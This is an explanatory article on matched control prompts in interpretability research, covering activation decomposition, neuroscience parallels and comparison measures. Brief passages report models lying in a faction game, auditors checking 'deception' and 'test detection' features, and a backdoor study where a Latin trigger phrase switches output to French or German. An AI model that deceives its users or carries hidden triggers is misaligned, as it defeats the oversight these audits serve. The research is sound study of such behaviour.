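# Matched control prompts: testing whether a model component's function depends on the task

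## What does a matched control prompt test?

A matched control prompt keeps the text, format and length of the original prompt but asks the model to do something else with the text, or nothing at all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal workings, use these prompts to check claims about what the parts of a language model do. A part may be active throughout a task without being specific to it, so researchers record its activity under both prompts to see whether it changes with the task.

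A prompt asks a language model how long a journey took, then gives the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15". Researchers find a feature, a learned unit of the model's internal activity, that is strongly active on the two clock times, and they might name it "journey time". A matched control prompt tests that name by keeping the sentence but asking how many words it has. If the feature is just as active on 9:40 and 11:15 while the model counts words, its activity doesn't support the name, and "clock time" describes it at least as well. The instruction has to come first in both prompts because, in the usual kind of language model, the activity at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A question after the sentence could not change the activity on the sentence.

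### What there is to record

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A time such as 9:40 usually takes up several tokens. At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. There are two kinds of layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains that attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within each position. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to read from. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, each of which outputs one number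 per position.

A typical neuron does many seemingly unrelated jobs, as Lindsey and colleagues note. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across neurons that recur in many contexts, rather than studying single neurons. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls these patterns features and compares them to words spelled from letters, since each feature combines neurons and a few active features together describe the model's internal state. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of all later MLP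 layers, as the interpretability company Goodfire explains. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million features in the version for Claude.

A feature is therefore part of a researcher's reconstruction of the model, whereas a head or a neuron is part of the model itself. The reconstruction can produce the same behaviour as the model through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this in a toy model whose workings were known in advance, where a cross-layer transcoder turned a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Researchers can still record the activity of each head, neuron or feature separately, and all three count as components in a matched control. A component's activation is the value or vector that it produces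 at one token position for one prompt.

### Why the name of a feature matters

Researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it is active and looking for what they have in common. Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels very rough. This procedure is weak because it does not by itself include near-copies of those passages with the supposed concept removed, and such near-copies could show that the label is too narrow.

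The mistake matters little for clock times, but it could mislead someone auditing a model for dishonesty. Suppose the auditor watches a feature labelled "deception", which is active when the model lies about a theft. If the feature is equally active when the model honestly summarises a story about the same theft and the same lie, it responds to the subject of the text and doesn't show whether the model is deceiving anyone. The auditor would then wrongly count the summary as evidence against the model. Similarly, if a "test detection" feature actually responds to the layout of exam questions, the auditor would conclude that the model recognises an evaluation whenever a prompt contains four lettered options.

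A feature can also stay inactive during the behavior its label describes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had 38 models play a game that rewarded lying about which faction the player belonged to, and all of them lied. The study's mechanistic analysis found that features in Gemma and Llama models with automatically generated labels related to deception were rarely active during the lies. A matched control exposes false alarms, but to find missed lies an auditor also needs prompts on which the model lies and a way to confirm the lies independently of the feature.

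### Two halves of a component's function

Describing what a component does means saying both what makes it active and how its activity affects later computation. Everyday labels don't separate the two. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and they grouped the features involved under names such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Some of these names, such as "Dallas", refer to something in the input, and others, such as "say a capital", refer to an effect on the output. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Recording the model without intervening would have shown all three groups active together, but not which depended on which.

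Comparing activations between a task and its control gives direct evidence about what makes a component active, but little about its effects. Later layers read selectively from the residual stream, so a component may output the same value under two tasks and contribute to the answer in only one of them. For example, the model could use the clock-time feature to work out a journey time of ninety-five minutes but not to count words. The feature could then be equally active in both tasks, and it would be wrong to conclude that it plays no part in computing journey times.

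Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, include this among several distinctions drawn partly from the history of neuroscience. A system may represent information without using it, and a component whose removal changes the behaviour may still be doing any of several different jobs. They note that in image-recognition networks, a unit's selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to its importance for the task. There is similar evidence from language models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected the five components that looked most specific to a number-comparison task in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Disabling them lowered performance by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

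Measuring a component's effects requires intervening on the model by removing the component's contribution (ablation), replacing its activation with one from another run (patching), or turning it up or down (steering). Strong steering can damage the model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning. When Anthropic steered 29 features over a range from −20 to 20, accuracy on a general knowledge test held up best between −5 and 5 and fell sharply further out. An effect on one task also doesn't show that the component is specific to that task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five heads whose removal clearly harmed copying, but only suggestive evidence that it harmed copying more than arithmetic.

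### Input, task and the combination of the two

The half of function that a matched control does address can be put exactly. Let x be the input (the sentence) and t the task (the instruction), and let a(x,t) be the activation of one component for that pair, reduced to one number per prompt, say its highest value on the sentence. Record it for every combination of a set of sentences and a set of tasks. Then

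a(x,t) = m + f(x) + g(t) + h(x,t)

where m is the average over all combinations, f(x) is the average for sentence x over all tasks, minus m, and g(t) is the average for task t over all sentences, minus m. The last term is whatever remains:

h(x,t) = a(x,t) − m − f(x) − g(t)

This is a two-way analysis of variance. The equation holds for any numbers, because h is whatever the other terms leave over, so it assumes nothing about how the model works. Only the sizes of the terms are informative. If every combination occurs equally often, the variance of the activations is the sum of the variances of f, g and h, so each accounts for a definite share of it.

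A matched control can distinguish three kinds of component by the sizes of f, g and h. A general-purpose input analyser has a large f and small g and h, so its activation varies with the sentence but not with the task. A task marker has a large g, so its activation depends on the instruction regardless of the sentence. A task-specific component has a large h, the interaction term, so its response to the sentence depends on which task the instruction sets.

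The second sentence in this example, "The train left at dawn and arrived at dusk", also has nine words but no clock times. The activations below are invented.

| Component | Clock times, journey task | Clock times, word count | Dawn and dusk, journey task | Dawn and dusk, word count | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input analyser | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | f = ±4, g = 0, h = 0 |
| Task marker | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | f = 0, g = ±4, h = 0 |
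| Task-specific component | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f = ±2, g = ±2, h = ±2 |

All three components have an activation of 8 on the train sentence under the journey task, and a researcher who looked only there could not distinguish them. The control prompt separates the input analyser, which stays at 8, from the other two, which drop to 0. It does not separate those two from each other. Subtracting the control from the task for a single sentence gives

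a(x,t₁) − a(x,t₂) = [g(t₁) − g(t₂)] + [h(x,t₁) − h(x,t₂)]

The f terms cancel because the sentence is the same, but g and h remain mixed. The second sentence is needed to separate them. For the task marker, the drop from the journey task to the word count is 8 on both sentences. For the task-specific component, it is 8 on the sentence with clock times and 0 on the one without. Subtracting the second drop from the first also removes g, leaving only the interaction, h.

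The component in the bottom row is active for only one combination, which makes it about as task-specific as a component can be, yet f and g each account for a third of its variance. A large f therefore does not rule out task-specificity, and real components will mostly be mixtures.

The terms also depend on which sentences and tasks are in the table. If every sentence had contained clock times, the clock-time feature would have had a large m and almost no f, and the table would not have shown that it analyses anything. Measurement error also affects the terms, especially the interaction, h. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applied the same decomposition to individual neurons, with languages in place of tasks and emotions in place of inputs. Averaging over languages reduces the error in the part of a neuron's response that all languages share, but most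 of the error remains in the interaction, where its contribution is larger by a factor of the number of languages minus one. In that study, error made up between 13 and 22 per cent of the raw interaction, too little to account for all of it. With less data, error could make up most of the measured interaction, so a value of h above zero is not enough to show that a component is task-specific.

### The same four possibilities in the brain

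Neuroscientists had already faced this problem. In *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain*, Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues (2020) asked whether the brain represents a word such as "bear" the same way for every question about it or differently for each one. They reanalysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people who answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 60 nouns, such as whether the thing was man-made. MEG uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields of firing neurons, millisecond by millisecond. Every noun appeared with every question, so each question served as a matched control for the others.

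Toneva and colleagues compared four hypotheses. If there is no task effect, brain activity depends only on the noun, so g and h are zero in the notation above. If there is no stimulus effect, it depends only on the question, so f and h are zero. Under the additive hypothesis, the noun and the question contribute independently, so h is zero. Under the interactive hypothesis, the question changes how the brain processes the noun, for instance by giving more weight to size when the question is about size, so h is not zero. For each hypothesis, they fitted a regression model that predicted the recordings from ratings of the nouns, the questions or both, then tested it on nouns and questions that were not used to fit it. The test was to match two predictions to two recordings, where guessing succeeds half the time.

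For most of the period between 475 and 550 milliseconds after the noun appeared, models that included the question predicted better than the model with the noun alone. This is near the end of the period in which the brain is thought to process a word's meaning, and the researchers concluded that only this last stage depends on the task. That conclusion relies on finding no detectable improvement earlier, in data they describe as too limited to rule out further effects.

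Choosing between the additive and interactive hypotheses was harder. Averaged over all sensors, the two models performed equally well, but the additive model performed better at the back of the head at 200 to 250 milliseconds, and the interactive model performed better over the left temporal lobe at 600 to 650 milliseconds. Each participant had seen each noun only once under each question, so the researchers could distinguish a true interaction from the noise of a single reading only by the particular form of interaction they had built into their model. They could have missed an interaction of another form.

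### The decomposition in language models

Language models are easier to test this way because the same prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from small numerical differences, and researchers can run as many combinations and paraphrases as they can pay for. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested the additive hypothesis on a model's answers. If a model kept its facts in a single store and only the way it retrieved them varied, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the question format. They tested OLMo-3-7B on facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, and used paraphrases to measure the noise. The additive hypothesis failed at every stage of training they tested, and in the finished model the interaction between fact and format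 accounted for 23 per cent of the variance. Because this test measured only outputs, it doesn't show which components are responsible for the interaction.

The interaction may be large in some layers of a model and nearly absent from others. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models from scratch and split their residual stream into an overall mean, a task vector and a token encoding, which correspond to m, g and f. In one experiment, each task was a loaded die, and the model had to predict the next roll. The interaction never exceeded 1.3 per cent of the variance that task and token together explained. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol comes next given the current one. The interaction's share rose from under 0.1 per cent in the first layer to 51 per cent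 in the last.

The contrast makes sense because the next roll of a loaded die depends on the die and not on the previous roll, whereas the next symbol of a Markov chain depends on the current symbol in a way that differs between chains. When the right output depends jointly on the input and the task, some part of the network generally has to combine them. This applies to the train example, where the right answer for the same sentence is "ninety-five minutes" under one instruction and "nine" under the other. A model that answers both correctly very probably contains task-specific components somewhere, and finding that the clock-time feature is not one of them is no evidence against their existence.

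Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, come closest to the train example. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences in which an event runs from one month to another, and the model had to complete a second interval of the same length from a new starting month. Because three months vary, the decomposition has a term for each month, one for each pair and one for all three. These are interactions between parts of the input within one task; the task itself varies only between prompts. In the middle layers, the term for the first two months was neatly arranged by the interval between them, as one would expect if the model had worked out how long the event lasted.

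One control prompt kept the three months but asked only which month follows the last of them, and another presented them as dates in a list and asked for the second. Neither requires working out an interval. The terms for pairs of months could still be strongly arranged by interval, although they made up only a small part of the variance. The three-month term, which was arranged by the correct answer in the original task, almost disappeared. Apparently, having two months in the prompt is enough to produce the arrangement by interval. Even within the original task, Arora and colleagues found that the other two pairs of months had equally orderly terms, but removing those barely affected the answers, whereas removing the first pair's term around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. A researcher who compared only the arrangement of activations would have concluded that the first pair's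 term doesn't depend on the task, even though the term shrank in the controls.

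## What should a control prompt hold fixed, and what should it change?

A control prompt can test only the features it changes, so the choice of control determines which explanations of a component's activity a researcher can rule out.

The controls in the table test a component that is strongly active on the clock times when the journey question comes before the train sentence. Each control keeps some parts of that prompt and changes others. If the activity drops, the kept parts are not enough to produce it. If the activity stays the same, the changed parts aren't necessary for it.

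| Control | Prompt | What is not enough, if the activity drops |
|---|---|---|
| None (the task prompt) | How long did the journey take? The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | |
| Null prompt | The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | The sentence alone |
| Length-matched filler | Here is another line of text. The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | The sentence with other text in front of it |
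| Same text, another task | How many words does this contain? The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | The sentence with a question in front of it |
| Same format, other content | How long did the journey take? The train left at dawn and arrived at dusk. | The journey question and a sentence of the same pattern |
| Same answer, another task | What is half of 190 minutes? The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | The sentence and the answer "95 minutes" |
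| Third condition sharing a suspected confound | Which of the times is later? The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | The sentence and a question about its clock times |

The null prompt is the easiest control to write, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If the component is less active without an instruction, the difference could come from the journey question in particular, from having any question, or from having any text before the sentence. A filler sentence tests the effect of any text, and the word-count question tests the effect of any question. The null prompt is still useful as a baseline, because comparing two questions doesn't show whether one raised the activity or the other lowered it.

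*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) shows why the choice of filler matters. It trained prefixes, short runs of vectors placed in front of a logic problem, to change a model's answer. One control used random vectors of the same size, and another used the trained vectors in a shuffled order. The random vectors moved the answer far less than the trained ones. Shuffling kept much of the effect in one model, Qwen3-8B, but removed most of it in another, Gemma. The order of the vectors therefore mattered much more in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B, which random vectors alone could not have shown.

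Changing the question can change more than the task being tested. If the model is asked to count words, it doesn't need to work out the interval, but the clock times also become irrelevant except as words. A component that is less active during the word count could therefore be one that works out the interval in the original task, or one that marks the clock times as relevant to the question. Asking "Which of the times is later?" separates these explanations, because the clock times stay relevant but the model doesn't need the interval. Researchers add a condition like this when they suspect a particular confound, something other than the task that differs between the conditions and could explain the result.

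Changing the content tests whether the component responds to clock times at all. Replacing the times with "dawn" and "dusk" also removes the digits and colons. A sentence about a Bible reading from Luke 9:40 to Luke 11:15 would keep the digits and colons. If the component were equally active on those verses, it would not be specific to clock times and would need a different name.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) partly automates this kind of control for features in the model Gemma-2-2B. A second language model writes prompts that keep the sentence structure and vary the meaning, and a program then groups features by how they respond. In tests that swapped one place for another, such as California for Texas in a prompt about state capitals, early features carried over at a rate of 64 per cent. Features that promote a particular output word were much later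 in the model, around layer 16 on average. The study covers only five short prompts, and it measures when features are active without intervening on them to test their effects.

The same-answer control matters most near the end of a prompt, where components that prepare the output are active. Researchers also use it in patching. Using several controls is standard advice in brain imaging too. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, an introduction to one imaging method, notes that varied control conditions give more confidence that an activation is specific.

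### Where the instruction has to go

The instruction comes first in every prompt in the table. To see why, number the tokens of the sentence from 1 upwards. At token i, an attention head computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

z(i) = w(i,1)v(1) + w(i,2)v(2) + … + w(i,i)v(i)

Here v(j) is the information the head can read from token j, and w(i,j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The shares add up to 1. The model's other operations, including the MLP layers, work on one position at a time.

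If the instruction comes after the sentence, every component, however task-specific, has identical activations on the sentence under both instructions. Before the first layer, the vector at each token of the sentence depends only on the token and its position, so it is the same under both instructions. The first layer computes its output on the sentence from those vectors alone, so that output is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. A researcher who overlooked this could conclude that every component was a general-purpose analyser, although the comparison had tested nothing. The comparison is useful only for checking the recording code, since any difference larger than rounding error means that something has gone wrong.

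If the instruction comes before the sentence, the attention sum at each of the sentence's tokens also includes the instruction's tokens. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) writes out this longer sum for prefixes of trained vectors, and it also applies to prefixes of ordinary words. The sentence's vectors at the input to the first layer don't change, but every attention layer can add information from the prefix.

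The length of the instruction matters because a head's attention shares add up to 1. Suppose the train sentence takes 13 tokens, with each clock time split into two numbers and a colon. At the last of these tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give 35 per cent of it to a 7-token instruction and 50 per cent to a 13-token one, regardless of their content. Some models also add a code for each token's position in the prompt, so a longer instruction would change the vectors the train sentence starts with. In many newer models, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens, which avoids the second problem but not the first.

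Instructions of equal length remove both problems. Each opening sentence in the table has six words and a punctuation mark, but researchers have to count tokens with the model's own tokeniser, because a number such as 190 may be more than one token. Replacing "9:40" with "dawn" also shortens the sentence and shifts everything after it, which is one of several ways poor matching can create a difference.

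Which tokens and layers can show an effect of the task depends on where the instruction stands:

| Position of the instruction | Tokens that can show an effect | Layers that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sentence | The sentence and everything after it | From the output of the first attention layer onwards |
| After the sentence | The instruction and everything after it | On later tokens that both prompts share, from the output of the first attention layer onwards |

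If the instruction comes last, the best place to compare activity is a later token that both prompts share, such as the word "Answer" or the marker that opens the model's reply. The instructions are a poor place to compare because they contain different words, and so are the answers, "ninety-five" and "nine". Activity at the shared token can show whether the model uses information from the sentence differently in the two tasks, but not whether the clock-time feature itself responded differently to 9:40.

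### The two-by-two design

Combining the train sentence and the dawn-and-dusk sentence with the two questions gives a two-by-two design. The activations below are again invented.

| | Journey question | Word-count question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock times | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Dawn and dusk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Difference | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

Clock times raise the activation by 3.9 under the journey question and by 3.8 under the word-count question. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

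(4.1 − 0.2) − (4.0 − 0.2) = 0.1

In the notation of the previous section, f is ±1.925, while g and h are each ±0.025. The value of h is a quarter of the interaction, 0.1, because the decomposition spreads it over four cells. The choice of sentence accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance, as expected from a general-purpose input analyser. That interpretation holds only if 0.1 is small compared with the variation between paraphrases of the same prompt.

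The train sentence alone also gives a difference of 0.1, but that difference combines g and h. If the activation on the dawn-and-dusk sentence had been 0.3 under the journey question, the interaction would have been zero and the whole 0.1 would have been an effect of the question.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

Psychologists used subtraction long before brain imaging existed. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, credit the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders with first applying it to thought. He compared how long people took to make a simple response with how long they took when they had to choose between responses, and treated the extra time as the time needed for choosing.

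Brain-imaging researchers later applied the same reasoning to brain activity. They scanned people in two conditions with similar inputs and outputs, subtracted one scan from the other, and attributed the remaining activity to the mental process that only one condition required. This method assumes that the conditions differ in a single process and that adding that process leaves all the others unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion.

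The first part often fails because tasks differ in more than one way. *Mind the gap*, a review of research on creativity, gives the example of studies comparing solving a problem by sudden insight with solving it by analysis. Insight can involve getting stuck as well as finding a new way to see the problem, so a difference in brain activity could come from either. The journey and word-count questions also differ in more than one way, so a researcher might add "Which of the times is later?"

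Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, objected to the second part. They argued that mental processes interact in the brain, so adding one can change how another works. They proposed a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, as the two-by-two design does. Researchers can then measure the interaction, which is h in the notation above. Pure insertion assumes that h is zero, so that the difference between two tasks is the same for every sentence.

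They illustrated the point with object naming. Recognising an object activates the inferotemporal cortex, a region on the lower side of the brain. Retrieving the object's name doesn't activate this region by itself, but it strongly changes the region's activity during recognition. A researcher who tested retrieval alone would have concluded that the region plays no part in naming. The same mistake is possible with a language model, where an instruction might affect a component only when the sentence contains a clock time.

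Pure insertion can nearly hold for one task and fail for another in the same kind of network, as it did with Yan and colleagues' loaded dice and Markov chains. A single subtraction would not have revealed the difference.

A factorial design can also show what two tasks have in common. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) used conjunction analysis, which looks for effects that appear in several comparisons, to find shared activity, and used interactions to find task-specific effects. In the invented example, the conjunction is that clock times raise the activation under both questions, by 3.9 and 3.8. This is direct evidence that the component responds to clock times in both tasks. A small interaction alone would not be direct evidence of this, because a component that is never active also has an interaction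 of zero.

### The same sentence with different instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) holds the model's output fixed and changes the instruction. One prompt told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The control prompt told them to write the same sentence without thinking about the word. The study measured how closely the model's activations at each token of the sentence aligned with a direction representing the word. Directions for other unrelated words provided a baseline.

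*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that all the models represented the word more strongly under "think" than under "don't think". The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. Most models still represented the word above baseline under "don't think". The study suggests that some attention heads read earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, so they carry the word forward from either instruction.

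One of the two instructions is also positive and the other negative. Further controls kept this contrast without telling the model what to think about, for example "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1 the gap was much smaller or disappeared, so whether the word is mentioned positively or negatively doesn't explain the main result. But the experiments used only a few prompt templates, and other wordings might give different gaps.

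A follow-up, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, tested 25 open-weight models and added a prompt with no instruction about the word. Nearly all the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. With "don't think", the representation was almost always at the same level as with no instruction, so the gap between the two instructions came mostly from "think" raising it. Comparing only "think" with "don't think" could not have shown this.

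The follow-up's prompts give the sentence, then the instruction about the word, and the model writes the sentence out. The first copy comes before the instruction, so its activations are the same in every condition, and the measurements had to come from the second copy. A reader of the study also suggested that a model told not to think about bread may need to keep track of bread as something to avoid, and could represent this in a different direction from the one the researchers measured. A return to baseline in the measured direction would then not show that the model had stopped representing bread.

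### Subtracting a prompt without an instruction

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, used null prompts to study how a question changes a model's activations, and they also presented the method as a "prefix lens" in *An Introspective Lens for Mining Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They put the same question, such as whether an object can be found in the desert or whether a prompt is malicious, in front of many inputs. For each input, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, then subtracted the recording for the same input without the question.

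This difference predicted the model's answers better than the activations without the question did. For the desert question in Gemma-2-9B, it raised a standard measure of how well "yes" answers can be separated from "no" answers from 0.86 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the malicious-prompt question, the activations with the question scored 0.66, compared with 0.62 without it. These results don't show which part of the difference comes from the particular question, because none of the quantities LeVi and colleagues define subtracts the effect of a neutral instruction of the same length. Only the prompt with the question requires a yes-or-no answer, so much of the difference could reflect that answer format.

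They also measured how much the effect of the question depended on the input. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the question over all inputs, then added this average to each activation without the question. They reported the remaining distance to the activation with the question as a fraction of the original distance, so 0 would mean that the question had the same effect on every input. In the notation above, the average is the change in g, and the rest is the interaction. For three questions about objects, the fraction was between 0.59 and 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For the malicious-prompt question, it was 0.97 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, so the average captured very little of the effect. The inputs may explain part of this contrast, since the objects were short and similar while the prompts ranged from ordinary emails to attacks.

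LeVi and colleagues also tried to isolate the interaction for each input. With Q for the question, p for the input and A for the activation, they computed

A(Q and p) − A(Q alone) − A(p alone) + A(neither)

This is the two-by-two calculation with the input removed instead of replaced. It was tested by ranking datasets by how much each would improve a classifier for malicious prompts. The simple difference between A(Q and p) and A(p alone) had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual benefit, whereas the interaction had none. The question and the input may still have interacted, because an interaction could be large and still be useless for choosing datasets. Removing the input also leaves a question about an object that never appears. The model may process such a prompt unusually, which would distort the result. Replacing the input, as "dawn" and "dusk" replace the clock times, avoids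 this problem.

### A control that shares the behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that continue an English prompt in French or German when it ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase. A feature that is active on prompts with the trigger might respond to the trigger itself, or it might be active whenever the model is about to write French. Random text would not reliably separate these explanations, because much of it would not lead the model to switch languages.

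Antoun and colleagues therefore compared three sets of prompts: English prompts with the trigger, ordinary requests to translate English into the target language, and random samples of training text without the trigger. Like the prompts with the trigger, the translation requests involve a switch of language, which was the suspected confound. They scored each feature by its F1, which is high only if the feature is active on nearly all the prompts with the trigger and almost no others. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the best features scored close to 1.

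The controls also exposed a feature that tracked the language of the output. In the final layer, the top feature for French was active on 95 per cent of the prompts with the trigger, but those prompts accounted for only 19 per cent of its recorded activity. It mostly promoted common French words, and Antoun and colleagues concluded that it reflected the model's choice of French.

A perfect F1 score did not show that a feature controlled the behaviour. In layer 15, the best features from the attention layer, the MLP layer and the residual stream all scored 1 for French. Turning up a residual-stream feature made the model continue 89 per cent of ordinary English prompts in French, compared with 2 per cent for the best attention and MLP features.

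The comparison was also looser than a fully matched control. Antoun and colleagues recorded features at the last token of the trigger, but the activations in the other two sets came from tokens in different texts. Neither set deliberately included the trigger's last word in other contexts, so a feature that responded to that word alone could also have scored close to 1. A prompt with the same three words in a different order would test whether the feature responds to the whole phrase.

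### Control tasks for probes

Control prompts are easy to confuse with "control tasks", which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 to test probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a token belongs to a clock time, from a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent the property clearly, but a powerful probe can also achieve it by learning which labels go with which words.

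A control task gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 1 for "train" and 0 for "left". Researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97 per cent on clock times and 95 per cent on the control labels, its selectivity would be only 2 points, and the 97 per cent would be weak evidence of how the model represents time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers control tasks in its section on probing.

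A control prompt changes the model's task and so may change its activations, whereas a control task keeps the activations the same and changes only the labels the probe has to learn. A probe can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A probe with high selectivity could read clock times equally well during the journey task and the word-count task, and a probe that works only during the journey task could still be accurate because it memorised words.

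## How are activations from two conditions compared, and what counts as a small difference?

Researchers studying one component over many prompts usually compare its average activation in the two conditions. For a whole layer on a single pair of prompts, they measure how similar the two activation vectors are, or how many active components the prompts share. Each measure can miss a change that another detects, and a difference on any of them is small only relative to some reference.

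### One component over many prompts

The difference in means is a component's average activation under the task minus its average under the control:

D = mean of a(x,t₁) − mean of a(x,t₂)

Changes in opposite directions cancel in this measure. Suppose a feature has activations of 8, 0, 8 and 0 on four sentences under the journey question, and 0, 8, 0 and 8 on the same sentences under the word-count question. These numbers are invented, like all those below for the train example. Both averages are 4, so D is zero, even though the activation changed on every sentence. Averaging the absolute differences gives 8. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) averages absolute changes for this reason. But random variation no longer cancels either, so the result is above zero even when the task makes no difference.

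Whether D is small also depends on how strongly the feature activates. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports a median activation of 518 among the active features at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. A difference of 5 would be negligible for a feature with that activation but large for one that never exceeds 8.

The standardised difference, often called Cohen's d, divides D by a standard deviation:

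d = D / s

The meaning of d, the difference divided by s, depends on which standard deviation is used for s. In the two-by-two design, the clock-time feature differed by 0.1 between the two questions. If s were the standard deviation of the feature's activations across sentences, and its value were 2, d would be 0.05, and the task would matter little compared with the sentence. If s were instead the standard deviation of the difference between the questions across sentences, and its value were only 0.05, d would be 2, because the effect would be very consistent, though still tiny.

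The share of prompts on which a component is active ignores how strongly it is active. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Some features were active on nearly every prompt but differed in strength between the four types. A share can also be based on very few prompts. One feature was active on 9 per cent of the paradoxes, or three prompts, and on none of the other statements.

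### A whole layer on two prompts

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors, A and B:

cos(A,B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A| is the length, or norm, of A. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It would still be 1 if every activation doubled from one condition to the other, so it does not measure changes in overall strength.

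Some models also produce high similarity scores for almost any two texts. The LessWrong post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared feature activations between texts. In GPT-2 Small, the average similarity was 0.503 for texts on the same topic and 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 0.825 and 0.695. (Elsewhere the post gives 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, which are also both high.) A similarity of 0.7 would therefore suggest related texts in GPT-2 but unrelated ones in Gemma.

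Jaccard overlap compares two activation sets, A and B, by dividing the members they share by all the members of either:

J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sets being compared can contain the features that are active on each prompt, or the tokens on which one feature is active under each instruction, for example tokens in the train sentence. In both cases, a drop in activation from 8 to 0.5 doesn't remove a member from the set if the threshold is below 0.5.

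Jaccard overlap also doesn't show whether one set contains the other. If the journey prompt activates 50 features and the control activates 25 of them and no others, the overlap is 0.5. Two sets of 50 that share 33 features have almost the same overlap, 0.49. Containment, the number of shared features divided by the size of one set, distinguishes the two cases. In the first, it is 0.5 for the journey prompt's set and 1 for the control's. In the second, it is 0.66 for both sets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses containment alongside Jaccard overlap to find pairs of features in which one is active on a subset of the other's tokens.

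### An invented overlap and its baselines

Suppose the journey prompt and the word-count prompt each activate 50 of 16,384 features at the end of the train sentence, and 46 of these are active in both. Together they activate 50 + 50 − 46 = 54 features, so the overlap is 46/54, or about 0.85.

| Comparison (invented) | Shared | All | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 50 | 0.15 | 99.85 | 0.002 |
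| Two unrelated sentences that share only 30 common features | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| Journey and word count | 46 | 54 | 0.85 |
| Journey and word count, without the 30 common features | 16 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Journey and its paraphrase, if wording matters as much as the task | 46 | 54 | 0.85 |
| Journey and its paraphrase, if wording matters less | 49 | 51 | 0.96 |

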